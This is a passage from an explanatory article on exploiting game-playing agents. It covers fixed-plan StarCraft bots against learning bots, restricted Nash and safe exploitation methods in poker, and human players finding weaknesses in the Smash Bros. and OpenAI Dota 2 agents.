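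The regret bound is too loose to be useful over a 110-game match. For these ten openings, it allows a regret of up to 546 wins, but a bot that never played the good opening would have a regret of 71.5. The bound doesn't rule out that worst case until about 1,250 games. UCB usually does much better than its bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a bot will find its counter within a tournament.

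A larger repertoire is more likely to contain a counter to the fixed plan, but it takes longer to search. In one of his AIIDE questionnaires, Scott said Steamhammer had 142 openings. Trying each once would take longer than a whole 110-game match. If only one opening beat the plan, the plan would win about 93 games during the search. Scott used a modified version of epsilon-greedy because Steamhammer had more openings than it could explore even in a long tournament.

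Steamhammer lost its learning data in a reset before SSCAIT 2021, and in the games Scott watched it had only about eight past games per opponent to draw on. In *Steamhammer in SSCAIT 2021*, he reported that it lost twice in a row to Ximp and twice in a row to WuliBot, both of which use a fixed strategy. He said this didn't happen when Steamhammer had its usual data. It tied for 12th place, and he estimated that it would have finished 10th with that data.

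### Fixed plans against learners at AIIDE 2023

AIIDE 2023 had 290 rounds, which gave learners far more time. McRave, by then a Zerg bot, still used a single opening against its three Zerg opponents, all of which learned from their results. Scott's *AIIDE 2023* describes the opening as an early spawning pool followed by mutalisks from one base. McRave won 99% of its games against InfestedArtosis, 89% against Microwave and 50% against Steamhammer.

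Microwave's files, which keep only the latest 200 games per opponent, show that it tried 36 different openings against McRave. It won 12% of the recorded games, and 18% of the 126 in which it used its most common opening. Scott thought Microwave's defences were too weak to survive the mutalisks, in which case changing the opening would not have helped much. Steamhammer won about half its games against the same plan, which suggests that the plan was beatable even though Microwave usually lost to it.

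Microwave won a similar matchup against PurpleWave. PurpleWave finished third with 57.70% of its games and Microwave sixth with 43.44%, but PurpleWave won only 29% of their games against each other, according to Scott's results table for *AIIDE 2023*. Microwave chose one zergling opening in 167 of the last 200 games and won 84% of them, even though PurpleWave had hundreds of games in which to adjust. Even InfestedArtosis, which came last with an 8% win rate, won 30% of its games against PurpleWave, and its 4-pool won 35 of 78. Scott suspected that Microwave controlled its zerglings unusually well. He also noticed that PurpleWave's overall win rate mostly fell during the tournament because its rivals learned faster.

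The other limit is that learning can't help a bot that has no good strategy to choose. Against BananaBrain, UAlbertaBot tried 11 strategies over 284 games and won only five, with no strategy winning more than two. BananaBrain was also learning, so it wasn't following a fixed plan, but bandit theory implies that the same limit would apply if it were.

A plan can stay useful for longer if its user drops it when the opponent adapts and returns to it later. Dragon, a Terran bot with seven openings, found that a late rush with a large group of workers could beat Steamhammer. Scott saw in the game history that Dragon won with the rush until Steamhammer switched to builds that stopped it, and then Dragon looked for an opening that exploited the new builds. Steamhammer still won most of the 288 games, but Dragon won 44% of the 171 in which it used the rush, compared with 34% overall.

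### Steamhammer's move from random openings to hints

Steamhammer did not learn at first. In *Survey*, his answers to the AIIDE 2017 questionnaire, Scott called its random choice of openings a form of "anti-learning" that confused other bots' learning. An opponent can still find a best response to a random mixture, but the search takes longer. An opening that easily beats one Steamhammer build may lose to another, so the opponent's openings end up with more similar win rates. Halving the gap between two openings' win rates roughly quadruples the number of games needed to tell them apart. Scott expected random choice to work less well against people, who could see which opening was coming and respond.

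Like ZZZKBot, Steamhammer had hand-set openings for known opponents. Scott removed them once the opponent model was working. He wrote in *no more enemy-specific strategies for Steamhammer* that he expected the bot to find surprising solutions and become harder to prepare for. In a test against Iron, Steamhammer lost the first game, recognised Iron's early factory and won the second game with an opening meant to counter it. Scott said the counter still lost more often than not, but he wanted the bot to treat it as the best of its poor options and try something else only occasionally.

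Scott returned to preparing Steamhammer for known opponents. For some tournaments he trained it against them in advance, or gave it a few selected and edited game records to start from. By AIIDE 2021 he had settled on a simpler method, which he described in *Release 3.5.10*. For each of nine likely opponents, he chose a few builds that had done well or looked promising and entered each into the records as a single fictional win. Steamhammer would then try those builds early and drop them if they lost. A large file of real results could do harm if the opponent had changed, because it would take many losses to outweigh the old wins, whereas a single fictional win carries very little weight.

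The hints didn't help against the strongest opponents that year. According to the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's 2021 results, Steamhammer lost all 150 games to Stardust, the champion, and won 25 of 150 against BananaBrain.

For AIIDE 2022 Scott published Steamhammer's records from its last 200 games against each opponent, now in the blog archive that begins with *Steamhammer 3.6 uploaded* (2023). They cover almost every mixture of preparation and learning:

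| Opponent | Preparation | Openings used | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAlbertaBot | Always play the best known opening | 1 | 96% |
| Dragon | Reuse last year's learning file | 11 | 82% |
| PurpleWave | One hint to try, one to avoid | 26 | 44% |
| Stardust | Scott expected to score about zero | 58 | 18% |
| BananaBrain | Two hints | 65 | 12% |

Steamhammer played the same build against UAlbertaBot 200 times. It surrounded itself with defences, waited for UAlbertaBot's rush to fail and then counterattacked. Scott turned off experimentation because any other opening would have lowered the score. Steamhammer's success was expected, since it was much the stronger bot and had won 92% of their games the year before. Still, the result shows that a fixed plan can hold up for a whole tournament against a bot that learns.

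The file for Dragon worked well partly because Dragon had not changed since the previous year. Steamhammer's score against it rose from 63% to 82%. Scott had also improved Steamhammer's defence, so the old data can't account for all of the increase.

Steamhammer tried 65 openings against BananaBrain, and the 59 that never won took up 72 of the 200 games. The best of the well-tested openings was one that Scott had hinted at, a large zergling attack that won 26% of 47 games when BananaBrain expanded too early. Steamhammer would have won about twice as often if the attack had kept up that rate in every game, but it probably wouldn't have, because BananaBrain could have adapted to an attack it saw every time. Over the whole tournament, including the games before these 200, Steamhammer won about 8% of its games against BananaBrain.

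Steamhammer's 18% win rate against Stardust is partly due to crashes. Steamhammer recorded no combat unit of its own in 14 of the 200 games, and for several openings the typical winning game lasted one second. If those 14 were all crashes that counted as wins, Steamhammer won about 12% of the remaining games. Crashes also distort what the bot learns, because each one adds a win to whichever opening it chose and leads it to try that opening again. Steamhammer played one zergling opening 16 times because of five wins, most of which were over within a second. But at least some of the improvement was real, since a mutalisk build that it first tried in game 112 won 16 of its 34 games, typically after a quarter of an hour of play.

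Several of its better choices came late. It didn't find a surprising zergling build against PurpleWave until game 167, and that build won 8 of 11 games. With 26 openings to compare, some will look good by luck over 11 games, so the build's true win rate may well be lower.

### Stardust and the undefended hatchery

Stardust, written by Bruce Nielson, who also wrote Locutus, won AIIDE in 2020 and 2021 without saving any results to learn from. In 2021 it won 95.63% of its games. Early versions fought with only two kinds of soldier, zealots at close range and dragoons from a distance, and controlled them very well.

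Nielson had left learning out of Stardust on purpose. In a comment under Scott's *AIIDE 2020*, he said that in Locutus he had relied on it to avoid writing proper reactions to what the scout found, and that it had caused embarrassing losses while the bot tried out unsuitable builds. He conceded that Stardust's lack of variety made it "extremely vulnerable to being countered", particularly now that anyone could download it and practise against it. A rival developer replied that the right counter was often not enough. His bot could gain a large lead in units from its opening and still lose because Stardust fought so well.

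Monster, a Zerg bot, was one of the opponents whose authors prepared specifically for Stardust. For an exhibition match in March 2021, Monster's author gave it a one-base build because that build had its best win rate against Stardust. Monster used a different plan against other Protoss bots. For SSCAIT 2021, the author added several "Stardust busters". Nielson patched most of the weaknesses they exposed, but one of these builds kept beating Stardust on BASIL, an online ladder for bots. It used a proxy, which is a building that a player puts near or inside the enemy's territory instead of at home.

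Nielson first worked around the proxy instead of stopping it. He reused his code for flying units over a defended entrance in shuttles to carry soldiers out of Stardust's own base, and admitted that this was more fun than "actually denying the proxy". It worked against Monster, which put so many defences at the proxy that it left its main base open to attack.

In July 2022, Steamhammer came across a proxy opening of its own, and Nielson's workaround failed. In the first game, described in Scott's *Steamhammer-Stardust game*, Steamhammer placed a hatchery, the main Zerg building, where Stardust would normally build its second base. The hatchery had no defences and few units near it, so a Protoss player should attack it at once.

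Stardust's scout had seen enough to show that the hatchery was defenceless, but the bot's rules classified the proxy as a blockade too dangerous to break. Stardust stayed in its base, built two unnecessary cannons and prepared shuttles. Waiting was risky because Stardust had only one base, and each minute gave Steamhammer time to add workers, defences and an army. Caution usually makes sense for the stronger side because a player who expects to win a long, ordinary game has no reason to gamble on an early attack.

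When the shuttles were ready, Stardust flew its zealots out unseen and sent them across the map. Steamhammer had enough units at home to make them retreat. The zealots tried to return through the proxy, which by then had defences and an army, and died there. Steamhammer broke into the base soon afterwards.

Steamhammer's opening relied on the opponent not attacking early, and Scott described it as a build for beating one-base Protoss players who attack late. It would have lost to almost any bot that attacked the hatchery promptly, but it kept working against Stardust. A second game on a different map went much the same way, and by 10 July Steamhammer had won a whole series. Its ladder rating reached a record 2905. Scott agreed that beating Stardust in most of their games had probably helped, so exploiting one opponent probably made Steamhammer look stronger in general.

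On 11 August Nielson uploaded a version that attacked the hatchery straight away, and Stardust won easily from then on. The exploit had lasted about six weeks at most. Steamhammer could have won hundreds more games against the old version, because Stardust had no learning with which to try another response. It took a person to notice that the rule was wrong and change it. (Developers of trained Go programs usually have no such rule to edit and have to retrain the program instead.)

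Scott hadn't intended this plan for Stardust, and another matchup involved similar luck. In *another Steamhammer-Krasi0P proxy game*, he described a proxy build he had written to beat TyrProtoss, which Steamhammer never used against that bot but which turned out to work well against Krasi0P. Scott said he kept specialised builds partly to discover such coincidences. A learning bot with a library of plans written for particular opponents can discover, without its author's help, that some of them work against others.

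Fixing one weakness didn't protect Stardust from others. The mutalisk build that beat it at AIIDE 2022 exploited a different weakness, and BananaBrain finished ahead of Stardust in that tournament. CoG's *Competition Result* (2022) also lists BananaBrain as the winner of that year's CoG tournament, the successor to CIG, which Stardust also entered. Stardust had placed first at CoG the year before.

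Nielson kept improving Stardust, and a later version expanded behind cannons and made heavy use of corsairs, Protoss fighter aircraft. In *CherryPi*, Scott analysed an SSCAIT game that this version lost to CherryPi, Facebook's bot from 2017. CherryPi could build up its economy because cannons can't cross the map to attack. It then traded units efficiently until the Protoss army was too small to threaten it, and won with a larger economy and army. Stardust made this easier by flying its corsairs over units that could shoot them down. One game is not much evidence, but it shows that an old program can beat a much newer one without any trick written for it.

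At AIIDE 2023, Stardust came second with 83.43%, behind BananaBrain's 84.54%, but its results varied a lot between maps. PurpleWave won all of their roughly 29 games on the map Destination but lost at least three-quarters of their games on each of four other maps. Scott thought the two narrow bridges on Destination made Stardust's attack easy to stop, and he called the bot strong but brittle. Someone who used the same plan against Stardust on every map would miss part of this advantage.

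### Preparing for a particular match

PurpleWave's author combined learning with preparation. The program's files record its own strategies and those of its opponents, and the author also coded responses to particular opponents. In *SSCAIT 2022 prospects*, Scott wrote that PurpleWave had shown how to beat Monster as Protoss, with an early one-base attack when Monster's build was weak. Krasi0, playing Terran, did the same. Monster did not identify what its opponent was building, so it could not adapt.

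Scott had seen this pattern before, in which PurpleWave was excellently prepared for the leading bots it was likely to meet in the knockout stage but occasionally lost to weaker ones. This is a reasonable use of an author's time in SSCAIT, because a prepared attack can decide a short knockout match before the opponent has enough results to learn from, while a loss to a weak bot in the round robin matters little if PurpleWave still qualifies.

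Bot authors in longer tournaments often give their learning bots saved results to start from. At AIIDE 2020, BananaBrain came with saved results for six opponents, and its largest file by far was for Stardust. Microwave had files for all 12 of its opponents. With these results, a bot can use its best known opening in the first round and still switch to another if the opponent has improved.

AIIDE's rules still allowed both approaches in 2025. Its *call for starcraft ai competition* for the eighteenth event, in 2026, lists scripting and opponent modelling among the techniques the organisers hope to see.

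## Limiting the loss when the opponent does not play as expected

In the three-opening example with equally skilled players, the challenger's model predicts that the target will play greedy 60% of the time, safe 30% and rush 10%. If that prediction is right, always rushing wins 62% of games. If the target's author has since made it always play safe, always rushing wins only 30%, while the equilibrium mixture would still win 50%.

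### Why a best response is brittle

A best response is chosen only for how well it does against the model of the opponent, so it can carry a large risk for a tiny gain. Suppose the model has the opponent playing greedy 32% of the time, safe 45% and rush 23%, which is very close to equilibrium. The best response is still to rush every time. It wins 50.6% against the model, so the challenger gains 0.6 percentage points over equilibrium play but risks losing 20.

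Li and Huang saw this in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve, with a six-card deck. The most exploitable best response they plotted was the one aimed at the opponent closest to equilibrium. That response could lose about 3 chips per hand.

The challenger can limit its loss by using the exploit only some of the time. If it rushes in half its games and otherwise plays the equilibrium mixture, it wins 56% of games against the model and at least 40% against any opponent. But this is a poor way to hedge, because the equilibrium mixture plays safe in almost half its games, and playing safe wins only 43% against the model.

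McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, called a strategy ε-safe if its worst case is within ε of the game value. The challenger can then look for the ε-safe strategy that does best against the model. With ε set to 10 points, that strategy is to rush 5/7 of the time and play greedy 2/7. It wins 59% against the model, and its worst case is 40%, the same as for the half-and-half plan. Adding a little greedy play improves the worst case and gives up little against the model, because greedy wins 65% against safe, the rush's worst matchup, and still wins 51.5% against the model.

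### The restricted Nash response

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly was too slow for anything much larger than rock-paper-scissors. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) showed how to compute one with ordinary equilibrium-solving software. They imagined a programmer who has studied an old version of an opponent and expects the new version to play, for example, 75% of hands the same way.

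They change the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and may play however it likes otherwise. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, describe this as a chance event at the start of the game that only the opponent sees. The challenger has to choose one strategy for both cases. A restricted Nash response is the challenger's half of an equilibrium in this modified game. If $\hat\sigma$ is the model, it is the strategy $\tau$ that maximises

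$$p\,u(\tau,\hat\sigma)+(1-p)\min_{\sigma}u(\tau,\sigma).$$

With $p=0$ this is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and with $p=1$ it is a best response to the model. In the StarCraft example there is only one step between the two:

| Value of $p$ | Challenger's strategy | Wins against the model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.51 | Equilibrium mixture | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 to 0.77 | Rush 9/13, greedy 4/13 | 58.8% | 40.8% |
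| Above 0.77 | Always rush | 62% | 30% |

The middle strategy beats the half-and-half plan on both measures. The challenger can treat $p$ as its confidence that the target still plays as modelled. If it is 60% sure, it should use the middle strategy, and it should rush every time only if it is more than 77% sure. These thresholds are cautious because they are calculated as if a target that has changed will play the worst possible strategy for the challenger, while most updates to a bot are not aimed at the challenger.

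Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with an equal or better worst case scores higher against the model than a restricted Nash response with $p$ above zero. Such a strategy would make the sum above larger, but the restricted Nash response already makes that sum as large as possible. In particular, if a mixture of a best response and an equilibrium strategy has the same worst case as the restricted Nash response, it scores no higher against the model.

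Greedy hedges for the rush with little loss, but matching pennies has no such third option. Each player shows heads or tails, and the challenger wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Suppose the challenger expects heads and shows heads with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$. If the opponent always shows heads, the challenger averages $\lambda$ points a round, $1-\lambda$ short of the best possible score. If the opponent always shows tails, the challenger loses an average of $\lambda$ points a round and falls $1+\lambda$ short. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy improves on this trade-off.

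### The poker experiment

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in millibets, or thousandths of the smaller bet. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

They targeted seven poker programs. To model each one, they typically recorded 5 million hands of it playing a simple opponent that called or raised at random, and counted how often the target took each action. They then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response in a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. For the restricted responses, they picked $p$ so that each one was exploitable for about 100 millibets in the simplified game. Each response then played the full game against all seven programs and against CFR5, an approximate equilibrium strategy.

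| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: worst other result | Restricted: against target | Restricted: worst other result | CFR5 against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −97 | 234 | −28 | 123 |
| A60 | 2170 | −701 | 582 | −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1048 | −557 | 293 | −29 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −89 | 111 | −20 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 | 68 |
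| S2298 | 33 | −50 | 31 | −11 | 17 |

A60, a weak program, beat every best response aimed at a different program but lost to all seven restricted responses. Restricting the response reduced winnings most against the weakest targets, and the restricted response to A60 won only about a quarter as much as the best response. Against the three S programs, which play close to equilibrium, the restriction reduced winnings very little. The restricted response to S1239 even won slightly more than the best response, which is possible because the "best" response is only best against an approximate model in the simplified game.

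S1239 and S1399 come from the same software and differ only in how long it ran, so they can reasonably represent two versions of one bot. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets from S1239, about 30% less than the response made for S1239. With restricted responses, using the wrong model reduced winnings by only 6 millibets, from 111 to 105.

In a second test, a program used the UCB rule to choose among four prepared responses during 1,000-hand matches. Two of its opponents, Bluffbot and Monash, were unrelated to the programs the responses were made for. Against these two, the restricted responses won more than the equilibrium strategy did, while the pure best responses did poorly. Two opponents are a small sample, but they are more like the opponents a program faces in a tournament than one it has already observed for millions of hands.

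### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can still lose more than equilibrium play would. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, asked whether a player could exploit an opponent and still guarantee the game value on average over the whole match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved the conjecture.

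The method depends on "gifts", which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected result even against an equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each game, the player adds its expected result, given what the opponent did, and subtracts the game value. Because the total uses expected results, winning by luck does not increase it. The player plays a best response to its model of the opponent only if the total covers the most that response could lose in expectation. Otherwise, it plays an equilibrium strategy.

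In the three-opening game, the account stays at zero. The equilibrium mixture wins exactly 50% against rush, greedy and safe, so the target's habit of playing greedy too often is not a gift, although a rush would exploit it. If the target also has a fourth, botched opening that loses 70% of games to everything, the challenger's account rises to 20 points the first time the target plays it, just enough to cover the loss from one rush against safe. If the target then plays safe against the rush, the account returns to zero, and the challenger has averaged (70 + 30)/2 = 50% over the two games. If the target plays greedy instead, the account rises to 50 and the challenger can keep rushing.

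The original algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for a game as large as no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini start from whatever approximate strategy the player has, and guarantee only that exploiting the opponent will not make the player's worst case worse. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) adopted a similar standard in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* because they considered the traditional one too strict for complex games.

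### Exploits with a certificate

The agent in Li and Huang's July 2026 preprint has a fixed risk budget and checks every strategy against it before playing. It starts with an approximate equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats the frequency of an action as a weakness only when a confidence interval puts it more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals remain valid however often the agent checks them, and under the paper's statistical assumptions, the chance of any false alarm in a match is at most 5%. The agent's model of the opponent includes only the smallest deviation that each interval allows.

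The agent then solves for restricted responses at several values of $p$. It applies $p$ separately at each decision instead of once per hand, a variant that Johanson and Bowling (2009) introduced in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*. For each candidate, the agent searches the entire game tree for the opponent's best reply. The certificate is the amount by which that reply beats the opponent's equilibrium result. If the certificate is within the budget, the agent may play the candidate exactly as tested. Otherwise, it tries a lower $p$. A wrong model can lead the agent to a useless strategy, but it can't make the certificate wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the model.

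In Leduc, the budget was 0.15 chips per hand, and the agent played 800-hand matches against 24 scripted opponents. The table gives average winnings above equilibrium in the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Largest possible loss (chips per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response, with the opponent's strategy known | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
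| Certified responses | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Binary gate: full best response after proof of profit | 0.034 | No certificate |

The paper's main result is that certified responses gained 6.2 times as much as the binary gate, and 5.8 times as much in a small version of Liar's Dice. The gate was a weak baseline, though, because it hardly ever acted. A restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 gained nearly as much as the certified ones and happened to stay within the budget, so most of the benefit came from the 2007 idea. The certificate matters because nobody can know in advance which $p$ is safe. In a smaller test, fixing $p$ at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

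Li and Huang also tested the agent against opponents that tried to punish it. One knew its strategy and played a best response in every hand. The agent's worst expected loss in a hand was 0.063 chips, which matched its certificate, while a version without a budget lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand. Another opponent pretended to have a weakness and then attacked the agent's response to it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, and the version without a budget lost 1.25. Across three games and 36,000 hands, no loss exceeded its certificate by more than the allowed error of 0.005. The largest certificate in Liar's Dice was only 0.003, so the test was a weak check of the certificate's accuracy in that game.

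The budget limits the expected loss in each hand, so an agent could lose 120 chips in expectation over 800 hands and stay within the budget. Ganzfried and Sandholm's account would not allow this. The certificate also requires searching the whole game tree, which takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc but is infeasible in StarCraft or Go.

The agent also needs enough data to confirm a weakness. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to an exact best response, but the agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation where the blunder occurred came up too rarely. In ordinary Leduc, a version of the method played 12 opponents whose errors were spread thinly over many decisions. It found something to exploit in one of them after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

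When an opponent's folded cards stay hidden, collecting more hands can fail to improve an estimate of how often it folds. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) considers an opponent who either calls a bet and shows its cards or folds and hides them. The cards are visible only when the opponent calls, so an estimate from those hands puts the fold rate at zero however long the match lasts. Guo's agent sometimes plays so that the cards will be shown unless the opponent folds. It then estimates the folds with each holding by subtracting the calls it saw from the number it would expect if the opponent never folded. These probes are also subject to a worst-case limit. In a simulation of a million hands against one opponent that folded too often, they raised the certified gain by about 43% compared with using public actions alone.

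### When a pure best response is the right tool

Hedging makes sense for a player that cares about the score and isn't sure which opponent it will face. A StarCraft bot author in that position can't calculate a worst case. They can still test a prepared opening against other bots and let the program abandon it after a few losses, as Steamhammer did with its hints, though neither precaution guarantees a result.

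A tester looking for weaknesses in a frozen agent has little reason to hedge, because the agent cannot change its play to punish the attack and a lost test game wastes only computing time. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) used a best response to measure the worst-case performance of an unchanging strategy. A hedged attack would make the agent look more robust than it is. The target in the example is exploitable by 12 points, but the middle restricted response would reveal only 8.8 of them and the half-and-half plan only 6.

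## Finding weaknesses in trained agents by playing against them

Reading a neural network's parameters, unlike reading a StarCraft bot's source code, doesn't show which situations the agent handles badly, so people usually find these weaknesses by playing against it. Before researchers began to train programs to look for weaknesses, players had already beaten several strong learned agents with simple tricks, some of them much better documented than others.

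### How to probe an agent by hand

A good first test is to put the agent in a situation that rarely came up in training. Against an agent trained through self-play, the tester could stand still, buy an odd item or refuse to fight. If the agent then behaves strangely, the tester changes one thing at a time to find the cause, because a player who wins with a new item and a new route doesn't yet know which of them helped.

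Repeating a winning trick helps show whether the win was luck. Suppose a player normally beats the agent in 10% of games and tries 20 useless tricks once each. On average, two of them will win anyway. The player should replay each apparent success in, say, ten new games and not count the original win. A useless trick would win five or more games in only about one of every 600 such ten-game tests.

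Skill is harder to rule out as the reason for a win. If a strong player wins with a particular plan, having them also play the agent without it shows how much the plan adds. If weaker players start winning too when given the plan, it probably matters more than skill. Published accounts of the best-known cases report only some of these checks.

### A fighting-game agent that fell off the stage

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a Nintendo fighting game in which players score by knocking each other off a stage. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play one character on one stage. The agent played older copies of itself for two weeks before they took it to two major tournaments. The paper lists results against ten players ranked between 16th and 70th, and the agent came out ahead against all of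 them, with 65 knockouts to 36 in total. It reacted in 33 milliseconds, which gave it an advantage over people, who take more than 200.

One player found that he could beat the agent, despite its speed, by crouching at the edge of the stage. The agent would not attack, and eventually it fell off the other side and knocked itself out. Firoiu and colleagues don't say how many times he did this. But crouching takes no skill, and the agent lost without being hit, so superior play can't explain the result.

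They suggested that the agent had never played against such an opponent, because it had trained only against its own past versions, which didn't crouch at the edge. The network also had no memory and chose each action from the current state of the game, so it had no direct way to distinguish an opponent who had just crouched from one who had been crouching for half a minute.

To add variety, the researchers trained six networks, one for each of six popular characters, against each other for several days. The new networks did not show the odd behaviour even though they also had no memory, which makes the lack of varied opponents a better explanation than the lack of memory. The researchers then trained further networks against these six. None found a similarly crude way to win, and the researchers "tentatively" declared the weakness resolved.

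They were right to be cautious, because the first agent's self-play had not revealed the crouching trick either; a person found it. The paper does not describe a second round of games in which tournament players tried to find weaknesses in the new networks.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that a learning program can find this kind of trick by itself if its opponent stays fixed. The researchers used two different algorithms to train agents against the game's built-in opponent. One produced agents that attacked and counterattacked much as people do. Agents trained with the other, Q-learning, consistently moved to the edge of the stage and invited a two-hit attack. The first hit landed, but the second missed and carried the opponent off it.

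### Tricks against OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes guarded by towers. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Some tournaments also include a one-on-one version, in which a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

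OpenAI trained a bot for the one-on-one game through self-play and brought it to The International, the game's annual world championship, in August 2017. In the days before the main show, the bot lost one game out of three to a professional called Pajkatt. He bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, much earlier than usual. Then he lured the bot into a fight it would normally have won, and used the wand to heal himself.

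OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains why this worked. During training, the bot and its copies could buy only a few dozen combinations of items, none of which included an early wand. The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had learned to do this from fights without the wand. OpenAI added Pajkatt's purchases to the list and continued training. Over the next few days, the bot won 10–0, 6–0 and 2–0 against three other leading players. One of them, Sumail, whom OpenAI considered the top one-on-one player, called it unbeatable. These results show that the bot had become stronger, but OpenAI did not report a rematch against the early wand.

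OpenAI also let visitors play the bot, and they played more than 1,000 games in which they tried to win by any means possible. Three kinds of trick worked:

- In creep pulling, a player lured the bot's creeps into chasing him as soon as they appeared. He did this repeatedly until dozens were following him around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Some players bought two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start. They used the speed to kill it once and then had to turn that lead into a second kill.
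- Several very strong players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five "razes", a hard-to-aim attack, in quick succession.

OpenAI called all three tricks exploits, but the last one is close to ordinary good play. It required a lot of skill, and the players who managed it were rated 6,000 to 7,000, at a time when 58% of players were below 3,000. Creep pulling is the clearest exploit, because the player could win without outfighting the bot. OpenAI gave no win rates for the tricks, so it isn't clear how reliable they were. Another player tried to distract the bot with couriers, the units that deliver items, and failed.

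OpenAI wrote that it could fix these problems the same way as Pajkatt's, but it turned instead to the five-player game, where it expected far too many strange situations for anyone to list in advance. In April 2019 it still described the one-on-one bot as exploitable.

### OpenAI Five's early losses

The five-player agent, OpenAI Five, lost two games to professional teams at The International in August 2018. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* adds that both teams spent some time trapping its heroes in situations it hadn't learned to escape. The defeats can be explained without a special weakness, because both games were close and the opponents were among the best players in the world, though trapping might have become a repeatable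 exploit.

More training largely removed this kind of loss. OpenAI trained a new version with about eight times as much computing power in total, and it won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose its first line-up to exploit two suspected weaknesses in the agent, against early ambushes and against unpredictable play. But OG could not test the idea over many games. In an interview quoted on the researcher Alex Irpan's blog (2019), OG's player N0tail said his team would win at least one of five more games and would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. Irpan expected that one of the thousands of people about to play the agent would find a simple trick to beat it.

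### Four days of public games

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone challenge OpenAI Five online in an event called Arena. OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to learn whether players could exploit the agent or beat it reliably. It switched off the agent's learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes, so every team faced the same agent.

Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord. Vice's *We Will Win* quotes the Swedish player Niklas Högström encouraging the others: "They are not learning, but we humans are." Players concluded from one of his games that the agent never destroyed its own damaged towers to deny the enemy the reward and was weak at split-pushing (attacking in several lanes at once).

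Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five. Only 29 teams won any, and they won 42 games in total, so OpenAI Five won 99.4%. This figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned. Most of those teams were probably losing, but without those games OpenAI Five still won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0%.

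One team beat OpenAI's bot ten times in a row, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The other 28 winning teams therefore shared about 32 wins, and most of them won only once. Luck is a poor explanation for the streak, because a team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, and almost every team's chances were much worse than even.

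The news article *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes the plan this team used every time. Its players split up to attack buildings in different lanes and avoided large fights. They killed the agent's creeps before the creeps could reach their base. This protected their buildings, which are much harder to destroy when the attackers have no creeps nearby. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes or to attack a building and leave. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the agent reacted.

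This may have worked because the agent had rarely trained against teams that kept refusing to fight. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Berner and colleagues say that it relied heavily on large group battles, so its copies presumably did too. Players could also exploit the hand-written rules that controlled the courier and the order in which heroes bought items. Training couldn't improve these rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called them "a clear weakness", though he thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility.

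OpenAI had known about the invisibility problem for months. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, about a 2018 match, describes human players escaping by turning invisible and says OpenAI was already working on it. The agent went from losing to beating the world champions with extra training, but that training evidently did not remove this weakness.

### Did anyone find an easy exploit?

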